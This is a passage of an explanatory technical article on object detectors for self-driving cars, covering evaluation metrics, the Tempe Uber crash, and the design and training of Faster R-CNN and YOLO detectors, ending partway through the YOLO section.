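# Object detectors for autonomous driving: how two-stage, single-stage and transformer designs differ, and what that means for safety

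## What an object detector does in a self-driving car

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds objects in a camera image or a laser scan. For each object it outputs a box marking the position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A street with six parked cars and two cyclists should therefore yield eight boxes, whereas image classification would give the whole picture a single label. In a self-driving car, those boxes feed into the software that decides when to steer and brake.

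*Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection* (Bernotas, 2026) divides detectors into three families. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. A single-stage detector predicts classes and boxes without a proposal step. A transformer detector starts with a set of learned vectors, called queries, and turns each one into a single box or "no object". Faster R-CNN is the classic two-stage design, YOLO is the best-known single-stage design, and DETR introduced transformers to object detection. PointPillars (single-stage) and PV-RCNN (two-stage) apply these two older designs to laser scans.

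Newer systems are more accurate than the original versions of all five, but they still borrow from them. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo model with up to 500 million parameters that encodes its laser points partly as PointPillars does, though PointPillars itself scores well below newer detectors in the paper's results.

### One frame, from sensor to brake

Sali, Meribout and colleagues (2025) complain in *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* that commercial developers keep most of their software secret. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its whole software chain, and its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes that chain for version 2.0.0.

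For each sweep of a roof-mounted laser scanner, a network called the backbone turns the raw measurements into a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds numbers describing one patch of the scene. The detector itself uses the feature map to output boxes. The software then discards boxes that fall below a confidence threshold, which Autoware sets at 0.35 for its standard laser detector and 0.2 for a camera-only one.

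Up to this point, the software processes each frame separately. The tracker then matches new boxes to earlier ones, gives every object an identity number and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker publishes its list of tracked objects ten times a second, and a car at 45 mph travels two metres between updates. A prediction module uses the lanes on a stored map to predict each object's path in the near future, and the planner searches for a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths. If no gentle manoeuvre would keep it clear, the car brakes hard.

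Besides boxes, Autoware gives the planner the raw obstacle points, which carry no class, and a grid marking areas the sensors cannot see. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, builds its driving software around one large trained model that still represents objects explicitly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, laser and radar data and outputs objects alongside learned features. The company keeps the objects partly because they allow correctness and safety checks while the car is driving.

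### Boxes in a photograph and boxes in a laser scan

Four numbers define a box in a camera image: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height, all in pixels. The box shows which part of the image a car fills, but not whether the car is ten or fifty metres away.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures that distance. The scanner sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Each return gives one point in space, and the points from a full sweep form a point cloud. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 177,000 points per frame in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of annotated driving recordings made with five scanners, and 34,000 in nuScenes, a similar collection made with one. The points thin out with distance, so a nearby car may return thousands and a faraway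 pedestrian only a handful.

Seven numbers define a 3D box: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for heading, the direction the object points. If a car's box is turned through 180 degrees, it covers exactly the same space, but the prediction module later in the pipeline will predict that the car will drive the other way.

| Detector | Reads | Family | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
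| Faster R-CNN | Camera images | Two-stage | 2D boxes |
| YOLO | Camera images | Single-stage | 2D boxes |
| DETR | Camera images | Transformer | 2D boxes |
| PointPillars | Laser scans | Single-stage | 3D boxes |
| PV-RCNN | Laser scans | Two-stage | 3D boxes |

Image detectors and laser detectors do different jobs, so comparing a published YOLO score with a PointPillars score is meaningless. Even a single design's scores can differ widely between datasets. Li and colleagues list PointPillars at 69.0 on the easier level of the Waymo dataset, while *Multi-Sem Fusion* (2022) lists it at 40.1 on nuScenes. The two datasets differ in their sensors, object classes and rules for what counts as a correct box.

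### What counts as a correct box

Testers compare predicted boxes with "ground truth", the boxes that human annotators drew. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 40 × 100 = 4,000 square pixels, the union is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 3,000 / 7,000, or 0.43. Under the common minimum of 0.5, the first prediction is a true positive. The second results in both a false positive (a box without a matching object) and a false negative (an object without a matching box).

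In 3D, the overlap is calculated from volumes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives the Waymo limits as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. These limits allow an error of about 80 centimetres along the length of a 4.5-metre car, and 20 centimetres for a pedestrian box 60 centimetres across. The nuScenes test doesn't use overlap, because laser points are often too sparse to support an exact outline. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes counts a prediction if its centre is close enough to the true centre, and averages the final score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The 4-metre limit accepts a box that is a full lane away from the pedestrian.

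Detectors are scored on precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. If ten pedestrians are in view and the detector outputs twelve pedestrian boxes, eight of them correct, precision is 8/12 (0.67) and recall is 8/10 (0.8). Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. Sali and colleagues want more weight on recall in driving, because a car must not miss a pedestrian.

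Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a threshold. The tester tries many thresholds, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. In the form that Sun and colleagues use,

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. Taking the maximum over all higher recalls irons out dips in the curve. Averaging AP over classes gives mean average precision (mAP), and many image benchmarks also average over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95 to reward tight boxes. AP ignores heading, which is why Sun and colleagues added a version that weights each hit by heading accuracy. Nor does AP distinguish urgent objects from harmless ones: a pedestrian on a far pavement counts as much as one stepping off the kerb ahead.

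### Anchors, label assignment and duplicate boxes

Many detectors start from anchors, which are reference boxes of preset sizes and shapes that repeat at every position of the feature map. The network learns how far to shift and stretch each one. The designer sets the anchor sizes by hand, and training never changes them.

An annotated image may contain one true car box and thousands of anchors, so training also needs a rule for which anchors should learn to predict the car and which should learn to predict "background". Engineers call this label assignment. A common rule assigns the car to every anchor whose IoU with the true box is high enough. Several neighbouring anchors usually qualify, so the trained detector tends to report the same car several times.

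Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code*, set out the standard remedy, non-maximum suppression (NMS), which detectors commonly run for each class separately:

1. Pick the box with the highest score and move it to the output list.
2. Compute the IoU between that box and every box still waiting.
3. Delete each waiting box whose IoU exceeds a set limit.
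4. Return to step 1 until no boxes are waiting.

Suppose three car boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the overlap limit is an IoU of 0.5. The second box overlaps the first with an IoU of 0.7, so non-maximum suppression removes it. The third overlaps the first by only 0.1 and stays. The procedure doesn't check whether two overlapping boxes show one object or two, so it can drop a person walking close beside another, which is a particular worry in crowds. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, though Bodla and colleagues found that the procedure takes little computation in practice because detectors first discard boxes with very low scores.

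### What each kind of error does further along

Missing a car in one frame may have little effect, because a tracker can estimate the car's position until the detector finds it again. But if the detector never finds the car, the tracker has nothing to track and the prediction module produces no path for the car. The planner may then treat the road as clear, unless it also uses the raw obstacle points.

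A ghost object, which is a box the detector draws where there is nothing, can make the car brake hard needlessly with traffic behind it. Autoware has an optional check that removes objects containing no obstacle points.

A misplaced box causes errors in an object's estimated speed as well as its position, because the tracker calculates velocity from successive positions. If a box jumps 30 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, the object appears to be moving sideways at 3 metres per second, a jogger's pace, until the tracker smooths out the jump. A wrong label affects the forecast of the object's movement, because prediction software generally assumes that vehicles will follow their lane and pedestrians won't. The car may therefore plan differently for the same box depending on its label.

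### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the approach from data the car recorded. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

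| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
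| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had a box for her nearly all this time, but her label kept changing, and under the software's rules this led to a wrong predicted path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her tracking history, which showed her moving steadily across the road, and instead assumed a goal typical of the new label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along the lane, and an "other" to stay still. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If the label "pedestrian" persisted, it could predict a crossing from their movement, but it never gave her that label.

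The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then delayed braking for one second so that the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

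The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version, the software labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included many other changes, so the replay cannot show how much keeping an object's history would have helped on its own.

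An AP score is computed frame by frame, so it would have counted the wrong labels as errors but would not have shown that the label kept switching or that each switch erased the history.

### Four questions about predictability

Accuracy measures how often a detector is right over a whole test set. Engineers who build a tracker and a planner on top of the detector also need to predict how it will behave, which means answering four questions.

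Sali and colleagues separate throughput, the number of images a system processes per second, from latency, the delay between capturing a frame and finding all the objects in it. High throughput does not guarantee low latency. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, something appears from behind a parked car. For safety, the slowest frame matters more than the average one, so it is important to know whether detection time has an upper limit. Some steps take longer when the scene is crowded. Autoware warns that its clustering of laser points slows down as the number of points grows, and advises against using it where processing time is critical.

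A detector's output should be repeatable, meaning that the same frame run twice gives the same boxes and two nearly identical frames give nearly the same boxes. In Tempe, the label for the woman changed several times in about a second while she kept walking.

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise at other scores. Without good calibration, a threshold such as 0.35 is only a setting that worked on a particular set of test data, and the same threshold on another detector may let through a very different share of errors.

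Investigators could trace the wrong paths in Tempe to a hand-written rule about object history, which Uber could then rewrite. The NTSB report explains the unstable labels only by noting that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. As with the history rule, an engineer can read a detector's anchor sizes and NMS limits and work out beforehand which scenes will cause trouble. Nobody can yet read a trained network's weights that way, so most of its failures have to be found through testing.

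## Faster R-CNN: propose regions, then classify them

Early neural detectors needed a separate program to suggest where objects might be. R-CNN cut each suggested region out of the photograph and ran a large neural network on it, which took 47 seconds per image. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) ran the backbone once per image and reused the resulting feature map for every region. That cut the network's time to about 0.3 seconds, but Selective Search, the program that suggested the regions, still took one to two seconds. It merged neighbouring pixels by hand-written rules, so more training data could not improve it.

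*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced Selective Search with a small region proposal network that uses the same feature map as the detection network. The proposal network learns from annotated boxes and adds about 10 milliseconds per image. The detection network, essentially Girshick's, then classifies each proposed region and refines its box.

### From pixels to 20,000 anchors

Faster R-CNN first resizes the image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. The backbone then turns a typical 1,000 × 600 image into a feature map of roughly 60 × 40 cells, with neighbouring cells 16 pixels apart in the resized image. The main experiments use VGG-16 as the backbone, with 13 convolutional layers.

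Every cell has nine anchors centred on it, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. The sizes are areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels. The shapes are a square, a box twice as wide as tall, and a box twice as tall as wide. The smallest upright anchor measures about 91 × 181 pixels. With 60 × 40 cells, the image has roughly 20,000 anchors.

The region proposal network slides a 3 × 3-cell window across the feature map. For each anchor at the window's centre, it outputs an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the anchor contains an object of any class, and four offsets that move and resize the anchor. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if a car moves by exactly one cell, its proposal moves with it, though this is not guaranteed for a shift of a few pixels.

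The offsets compare a box with its anchor. If x and y are the centre of the box, w and h its width and height, and the subscript a marks the anchor's values, then

t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a  t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a

t_w = log(w / w_a)  t_h = log(h / h_a)

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 80 pixels wide and 170 tall, and its centre lies 5 pixels to the right of the centre of a 91 × 181 anchor. The correct offsets are t_x = 5/91 = 0.05, t_y = 0, t_w = log(80/91) = −0.13 and t_h = log(170/181) = −0.06. The detector reverses the formulas to turn predicted offsets back into a box. The offsets are relative to the anchor's size, so an error of 0.1 in t_x shifts the box by 9 pixels on this anchor and 36 on the largest upright one.

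### Which anchors learn what

During training, an anchor is positive if its IoU with any true box is above 0.7, and negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. The anchor that overlaps each true box most is also positive, even if its IoU is below 0.7, so that every object has a positive anchor. The remaining anchors play no part in training.

The cases that need this last rule may be common, although Ren and colleagues added it for "rare cases". Each anchor size is double the previous one, so a square object 180 pixels across falls between the 128-pixel and 256-pixel anchors and reaches an IoU of only about 0.5 with either.

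Each training step draws 256 anchors at random from one image, at most half of them positive, because background anchors would otherwise swamp the rest. Training then minimises

L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(p_i, p_i*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ p_i* L_reg(t_i, t_i*)

Here p_i is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object, and p_i* is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. L_reg compares the predicted offsets t_i with the correct ones t_i*. Each offset error d contributes 0.5d² when |d| is below 1 and |d| − 0.5 otherwise, which keeps a few badly wrong boxes from dominating the loss. Multiplying by p_i* removes the box term for background anchors, which have no correct box.

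N_cls is 256, N_reg is about 2,400 (the number of cells), and λ is 10, which gives the two terms roughly equal weight. Varying λ from 1 to 100 changed mAP by only about one point on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes.

### From 20,000 anchors to 300 regions

After the network adjusts the anchors, non-maximum suppression with an IoU threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. The 300 with the highest objectness scores go to the second network.

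Ren and colleagues tested what each output contributes by feeding different proposals to one fixed second network. The network reached 56.8 mAP with the top 300 proposals and 55.1 with the top 100. When they ignored the scores and picked 100 proposals at random, it reached only 44.6. With 300 unadjusted anchors, it reached 52.1.

A proposal may cover ten cells of the feature map or a thousand, but the second network needs an input of fixed size. Region pooling therefore divides the proposal's part of the map into a 7 × 7 grid and keeps the largest value of each feature in each square. A proposal of 224 × 448 pixels covers 14 × 28 cells, so each square summarises 2 × 4 cells.

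The second network uses these pooled features to output a probability for each class and for "background", along with four new offsets per class, this time relative to the proposal. When this network is trained, a proposal takes the class of a true box if their IoU is at least 0.5, and otherwise counts as background. Finally, the detector applies non-maximum suppression for each class and a confidence threshold.

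### The hand-set choices

| Choice | Value in 2015 | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | Shorter side 600 pixels | How many pixels a distant object gets |
| Cell spacing | 16 pixels | How finely the feature map samples the image |
| Anchor sizes | 128², 256², 512² pixels | Which object sizes are easy to propose |
| Anchor shapes | 1:1, 1:2, 2:1 | Which outlines are easy to propose |
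| Anchor IoU limits | 0.7 and 0.3 | Which anchors learn "object", "background" or nothing |
| Anchors crossing the image edge | Left out of training | How many examples come from the edges of the frame |
| Anchor sample and loss weight | 256 per image, λ = 10 | The balance between finding objects and placing boxes |
| NMS limit for proposals | 0.7 | How far two proposals may overlap |
| Proposals kept | 300 | The most regions the second network can examine |
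| Pooling grid | 7 × 7 | How much detail of each region survives |
| IoU limit in the second stage | 0.5 | How loose a box may be and still count as an object |
| Final NMS limit and confidence threshold | Set by the user | Which finished boxes the planner receives |

Anchor sizes make some objects much harder to propose than others, even though the offsets can shrink or enlarge any anchor. A distant pedestrian might measure 30 × 70 pixels in the resized image. The smallest anchor has about eight times that area, so even an anchor that contains the whole person has an IoU of only 0.13. The highest-overlap rule still makes an anchor positive, but the network has to learn to shrink it to about a third of its width. Ren and colleagues added a 64² anchor for COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes and many small objects.

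Designers can also fit anchors to a single class. *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gave every anchor the average pedestrian's proportions, with a width 0.41 times the height, and used nine heights starting at 40 pixels. They argue that anchors of the wrong shape match few real pedestrians and add noise to training. On PASCAL VOC, which contains many kinds of object, shape hardly mattered once there were three sizes. Square anchors alone scored 69.8 mAP, and all nine combinations of size and shape scored 69.9.

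Training and test settings can matter as much as a new design. In *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) retrained Faster R-CNN on COCO and scored 31.6 AP, compared with the 26.3 an earlier team had reported using the same backbone. They attributed the gap to larger images, more regions per training step, an extra 32² anchor and 1,000 proposals at test time instead of 300.

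### What the second stage buys

The first network evaluates every anchor using a 3 × 3 window of cells, whatever the anchor's size. The second network uses features pooled from the proposed box, so they fit the object better. To test whether the proposal step helps, Ren and colleagues skipped it and fed about 20,000 unadjusted boxes straight to the second network, and the mAP fell from 58.7 to 53.8. This supports using proposals within this design, but it is weak evidence about later single-stage detectors, whose designers built and trained them to work without proposals.

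Proposals also help engineers diagnose failures. If a pedestrian is missing from the output, they can tell which half of the detector failed by checking whether any proposal covered the pedestrian. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) systematically diagnosed missed objects in Faster R-CNN and in RetinaNet, a single-stage detector that classifies every anchor directly. Both detectors had the same type of backbone and were trained on the same COCO images. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed about 29% of the objects in the COCO test and RetinaNet missed 33%. The table shows where the missed objects were lost.

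| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal or anchor covered the object well enough | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Refinement moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Classified as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Classified as another object | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Final NMS kept a badly placed box over a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Miller and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a region has a high objectness score but the detector outputs no box there, because it may have missed an object. They point out that whenever the second network classified an object as background, the first had proposed it. But that is true almost by definition, because they only put a miss in this category if a box had covered the object. They did not build the alarm or count how often it would go off over empty road. With up to 1,000 proposals per image, most of them background, false alarms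 could be a serious problem.

### What it costs

The second network can only adjust the boxes it receives, so it cannot detect an object that the first network never proposes. In the COCO test this happened to about 6 in 100 objects, compared with 2 in 100 for RetinaNet, which had 163,206 anchors on a 640 × 480 image where Faster R-CNN had 1,000 proposals. With two larger backbones, missing proposals still accounted for 19 to 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses, which suggests that the cause is the architecture or the way it is trained. Faster R-CNN still missed fewer objects overall than RetinaNet, though a different confidence threshold could change this.

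The breakdown of misses also depends on the images. On low-light photographs, only 7% of Faster R-CNN's misses came from missing proposals. On pictures from robots exploring underground, 83% of the misses were objects classified as background. None of these test sets consists of driving scenes, so an engineer would have to repeat the analysis on road images.

A second stage can make a detector worse. Zhang and colleagues tested pedestrian detection on Caltech, a dataset of street images filmed from a car, and averaged the miss rate over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. The region proposal network alone had a miss rate of 14.9%, and adding Girshick's second network raised it to 20.2%.

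They blame part of this on region pooling. At 16 pixels per cell, a 30 × 70 pixel pedestrian covers about 2 × 4 cells, and stretching those over a 7 × 7 grid only repeats the same few values. Halving the cell spacing to 8 pixels reduced the miss rate to 16.2%, and extra training on background patches that resemble people reduced it to 14.3%. The slow R-CNN method, which crops each region from the original photograph, had a miss rate of 13.1%. The second stage therefore helps with small pedestrians when it adds detail that the first stage lacked.

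### Three repairs

Feature pyramids make small objects easier to detect. A backbone produces several maps in sequence, and the early ones have fine detail but features that are less useful for recognising objects. Lin and colleagues start from the last map, double its resolution, add the next finer map, and repeat until they have a map with one cell for every 4 × 4 block of pixels. Each level gets anchors of one size, from 32² pixels on the finest to 512² on the coarsest, and the detector pools features for small regions from fine levels and for large regions from coarse ones. The 30 × 70 pixel pedestrian now covers about 8 × 18 cells on the finest level, enough to fill the pooling grid, and can reach an IoU of about 0.5 with an anchor.

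On COCO, average recall for small objects, which measures how well 1,000 proposals cover them, rose from 32.0 to 44.9. Using 750,000 anchors on the finest map alone gave a recall of only 35.1, so the number of anchors does not explain the gain from the pyramid, which has about 200,000.

The original region pooling rounds the edges of each proposal to whole cells. When cells are 16 pixels apart, this can move an edge by up to 8 pixels, which is more than a quarter of the width of a pedestrian 30 pixels wide. Mask R-CNN, a 2017 extension of Faster R-CNN, replaced this pooling with RoIAlign, which keeps the exact edges and interpolates between neighbouring cells.

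The second network is trained to accept any proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5, which does little to make it reject boxes that are only roughly right. Raising this threshold to 0.7 leaves too few good examples to train on, since only 2.9% of the first network's proposals overlap a true box that well. *Cascade R-CNN* (Cai and Vasconcelos, 2019) instead chains three second-stage networks with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Each network after the first trains on boxes that the previous one has refined, so good examples remain plentiful as the threshold rises. This added about 2 to 4 points of AP across several two-stage detectors.

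### Two-stage camera detectors in 2025 and 2026

Faster R-CNN is still a common baseline, but it rarely ranks first. In Bernotas's road-scene benchmark, a version with a feature pyramid scored well below two YOLO models and a transformer detector. Its training recipe may explain part of the gap, because it peaked after 14 of 100 passes through the training data, while the other four detectors improved until at least the 83rd.

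*Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger, 2026) compares Faster R-CNN with YOLOv5, a single-stage detector from 2020. Faster R-CNN scored slightly higher with 2,000 training images and lower with 3,000 or 5,000. The paper still recommends Faster R-CNN for poor light, citing an mAP of 32.8 against 30.6 for YOLOv5. But that Faster R-CNN was trained on 5,000 images and that YOLOv5 on 2,000 smaller ones, and neither figure measures performance in poor light specifically. When trained on the same 5,000 images, YOLOv5 scored 37.1.

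Neither of these road-scene comparisons supports the survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), which still calls Faster R-CNN a leading choice where accuracy matters most and includes autonomous driving among its examples. PV-RCNN applies the two-stage idea to laser scans, using the original points to refine its proposals.

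## YOLO: predict every box in one pass

YOLO, short for "you only look once", predicts every box and its class in a single pass over the whole image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. The paper's main model processed 45 images per second, compared with 7 for Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone. Other teams have since replaced nearly every part of the original YOLO design.

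### A grid of 49 cells

The detector resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels. Its 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers then turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell covers 64 × 64 pixels. During training, the cell that contains the centre of an object has to predict that object.

Each cell outputs two boxes and one set of class probabilities. Each box has five numbers: two for the position of its centre within the cell, two for its width and height as fractions of the image, and one for confidence. With PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, a cell outputs 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers, and the whole grid produces 98 boxes.

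The confidence should equal the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's IoU with the true box. At test time, the detector multiplies the confidence by each class probability to get the final scores. A box with a confidence of 0.8 in a cell with a "car" probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a car. A low score can therefore mean doubt about whether there is an object, what it is or where its edges are.

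The two boxes have no preset shapes. For each object, training selects whichever of the cell's boxes currently has the higher IoU with the true box, and only that box learns from the object's position. Over time the two specialise in different sizes and shapes. Training minimises a sum of squared errors:

L = 5 Σ_obj [(x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)² + (√w − √ŵ)² + (√h − √ĥ)²]

  + Σ_obj (C − Ĉ)² + 0.5 Σ_empty (C − Ĉ)² + Σ_cells Σ_c (p(c) − p̂(c))²

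Here x, y, w and h describe a box, C is its confidence, p(c) is the probability of class c, and a hat marks the correct value. Σ_obj sums over the boxes selected for an object, Σ_empty over all other boxes, and Σ_cells over the cells that contain an object's centre.

If an image contains three cars, training fits three predicted boxes to them and only pushes the confidence of the other 95 toward zero. The loss from those 95 can outweigh the rest and make training diverge, so Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of the empty boxes and multiplied the position terms by five. Taking square roots of width and height makes the loss penalize a given error more on a small box. The penalty for being 10 pixels too wide is about seven times as large for a 50-pixel-wide box as for a 400-pixel-wide one.

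### Three pedestrians in one cell

Each cell predicts only two boxes, so it cannot report three objects. Redmon and colleagues note that the model detects flocks of birds poorly, and a distant group of pedestrians poses the same problem. When a 1,920 × 1,080 camera frame is resized to fit the detector's input, each cell covers about 274 × 154 pixels of the original. If three pedestrians have their centres in that area, the detector misses at least one. If a pedestrian and a cyclist have their centres there, they share one set of class probabilities, so the cell cannot give both a high score under the right label. More training data would not remove this limit, but an engineer can work it out from the grid before testing.

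The first YOLO was also less accurate overall. When both models used the VGG-16 backbone and the same training photographs, YOLO scored 66.4 mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 and Faster R-CNN scored 73.2. Faster R-CNN also used larger images, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the main YOLO model's errors were badly placed boxes.

Girshick's Fast R-CNN was almost three times as likely as YOLO to put a high-scoring box on empty background. Redmon and colleagues attributed this to Fast R-CNN judging each region without the surrounding scene. YOLO's fully connected layers let it use the whole image to predict each box. Later versions dropped those layers, so an assessor should not assume that they share this advantage.

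### Anchors from clustering, and three grids

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) traces the main changes in later versions. YOLOv2 (2016) added anchors, but took their sizes from the training data. A clustering algorithm sorts the true boxes into groups of similar width and height, and one typical box from each group becomes an anchor. The designer still chooses the number of groups, and the anchors suit only the data they came from. For example, anchors clustered on motorway recordings would include few upright pedestrian shapes.

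YOLOv3 (2018) predicts boxes on three grids instead of one. The finest grid handles small objects and the coarsest handles large ones, similar to the feature pyramids that improved Faster R-CNN.

Current versions usually take an image of 640 × 640 pixels and place the cells of their three grids 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. That gives 640/8 = 80 cells along each side of the finest grid, then 40, then 20. Each cell predicts one box, so the number of prediction slots is

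80² + 40² + 20² = 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400.

Every slot holds four numbers for the box and one score per class, or 84 numbers for COCO's 80 classes. The number of slots depends only on the image size, so an empty road and a crowded crossing both produce 8,400 candidates at 640 × 640 pixels and 33,600 at 1,280 × 1,280.

With cells only 8 pixels apart, two people rarely have their centres in the same cell, which largely removes the first YOLO's 2016 limit on grouped objects. But many cells can now predict boxes for the same car, so a detector with thousands of overlapping predictions depends on non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. In the first YOLO, that step added only 2 to 3 points of mAP.

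### Focal loss against the flood of background

Almost all of those slots contain background. Faster R-CNN deals with this imbalance by training on a sample of 256 anchors, and the first YOLO gave every empty box the same reduced weight. RetinaNet introduced another solution in 2017, as Roman, Sirjue and colleagues (2026), in *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, note in their survey. Its focal loss keeps all the anchors but gives little weight to those that the network already classifies well:

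FL(p) = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, α is a fixed weight that balances objects against background, and γ is usually 2. With γ = 0, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted classification loss.

Suppose the network correctly assigns a probability of 0.99 to background for each of 100,000 anchors, but gives a hard-to-see pedestrian a probability of only 0.1. Leaving α aside, the ordinary loss totals about 1,005 for the background and 2.3 for the pedestrian, so training would mostly refine background predictions that are already correct. With γ = 2, the background total falls to 0.1, while the pedestrian still contributes 1.9.

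The same weighting magnifies the effect of annotation mistakes. If annotators missed a pedestrian whom the network correctly detects, the loss counts the detection as a serious error on background, and training strongly discourages similar detections.

### Boxes without anchors

YOLOX (2021) and YOLOv8 (2023) removed anchors again, so the designer no longer has to choose their sizes or shapes. A YOLOX cell predicts the centre, width and height of the box directly, while a YOLOv8 cell predicts the distances from its own centre to the box's four sides. If a YOLOv8 cell predicts 20 pixels to the left side, 16 to the right, 60 to the top and 50 to the bottom, the box is 36 pixels wide and 110 tall.

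YOLOv8 and several of its successors limit how large a box can be. For the distance from a cell's centre to each side of the box, the network outputs probabilities for 16 steps numbered 0 to 15, takes their probability-weighted average and multiplies it by the cell spacing. On the coarsest grid, where cells are 32 pixels apart, the longest possible distance is 15 × 32 = 480 pixels, so no box can be wider than 960 pixels. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, the network therefore cannot draw a complete box around a lorry that fills more than three-quarters of the width.

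The training method behind these steps is called distribution focal loss, though it concerns box edges, not background. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed it from the latest model released by Ultralytics, which also makes YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. When they compared versions of the new model trained on 1,280-pixel images, removing the loss raised AP for large objects from 61.8 to 64.0.

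### Which cells learn from an object

Without anchors, training needs another way to decide which cells should learn from each object. YOLOv8 and YOLO26 use task-aligned assignment, a method from a detector called TOOD. The candidates are the cells whose centres lie inside the true box. Each one gets a score

t = s^α × u^β

where s is the probability that the cell currently gives to the correct class, and u is the IoU between its current box and the true one. The cells with the highest t become the positive examples. The designer sets α and β, which are separate from the α in focal loss. TOOD used 1 and 6, which strongly favours well-placed boxes. A cell with s = 0.9 and u = 0.6 gets 0.04, while one with s = 0.6 and u = 0.8 gets 0.16. The aim is for high confidence to go with an accurate box.

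Unlike in Faster R-CNN, the choice of positive examples depends on the network's own predictions and shifts as training proceeds.

Cell centres on the finest grid are 8 pixels apart, so an object less than 8 pixels wide can fall between them and have no candidates. The network then learns nothing about that object during training. If a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 640, this can happen to pedestrians less than 24 pixels wide in the original.

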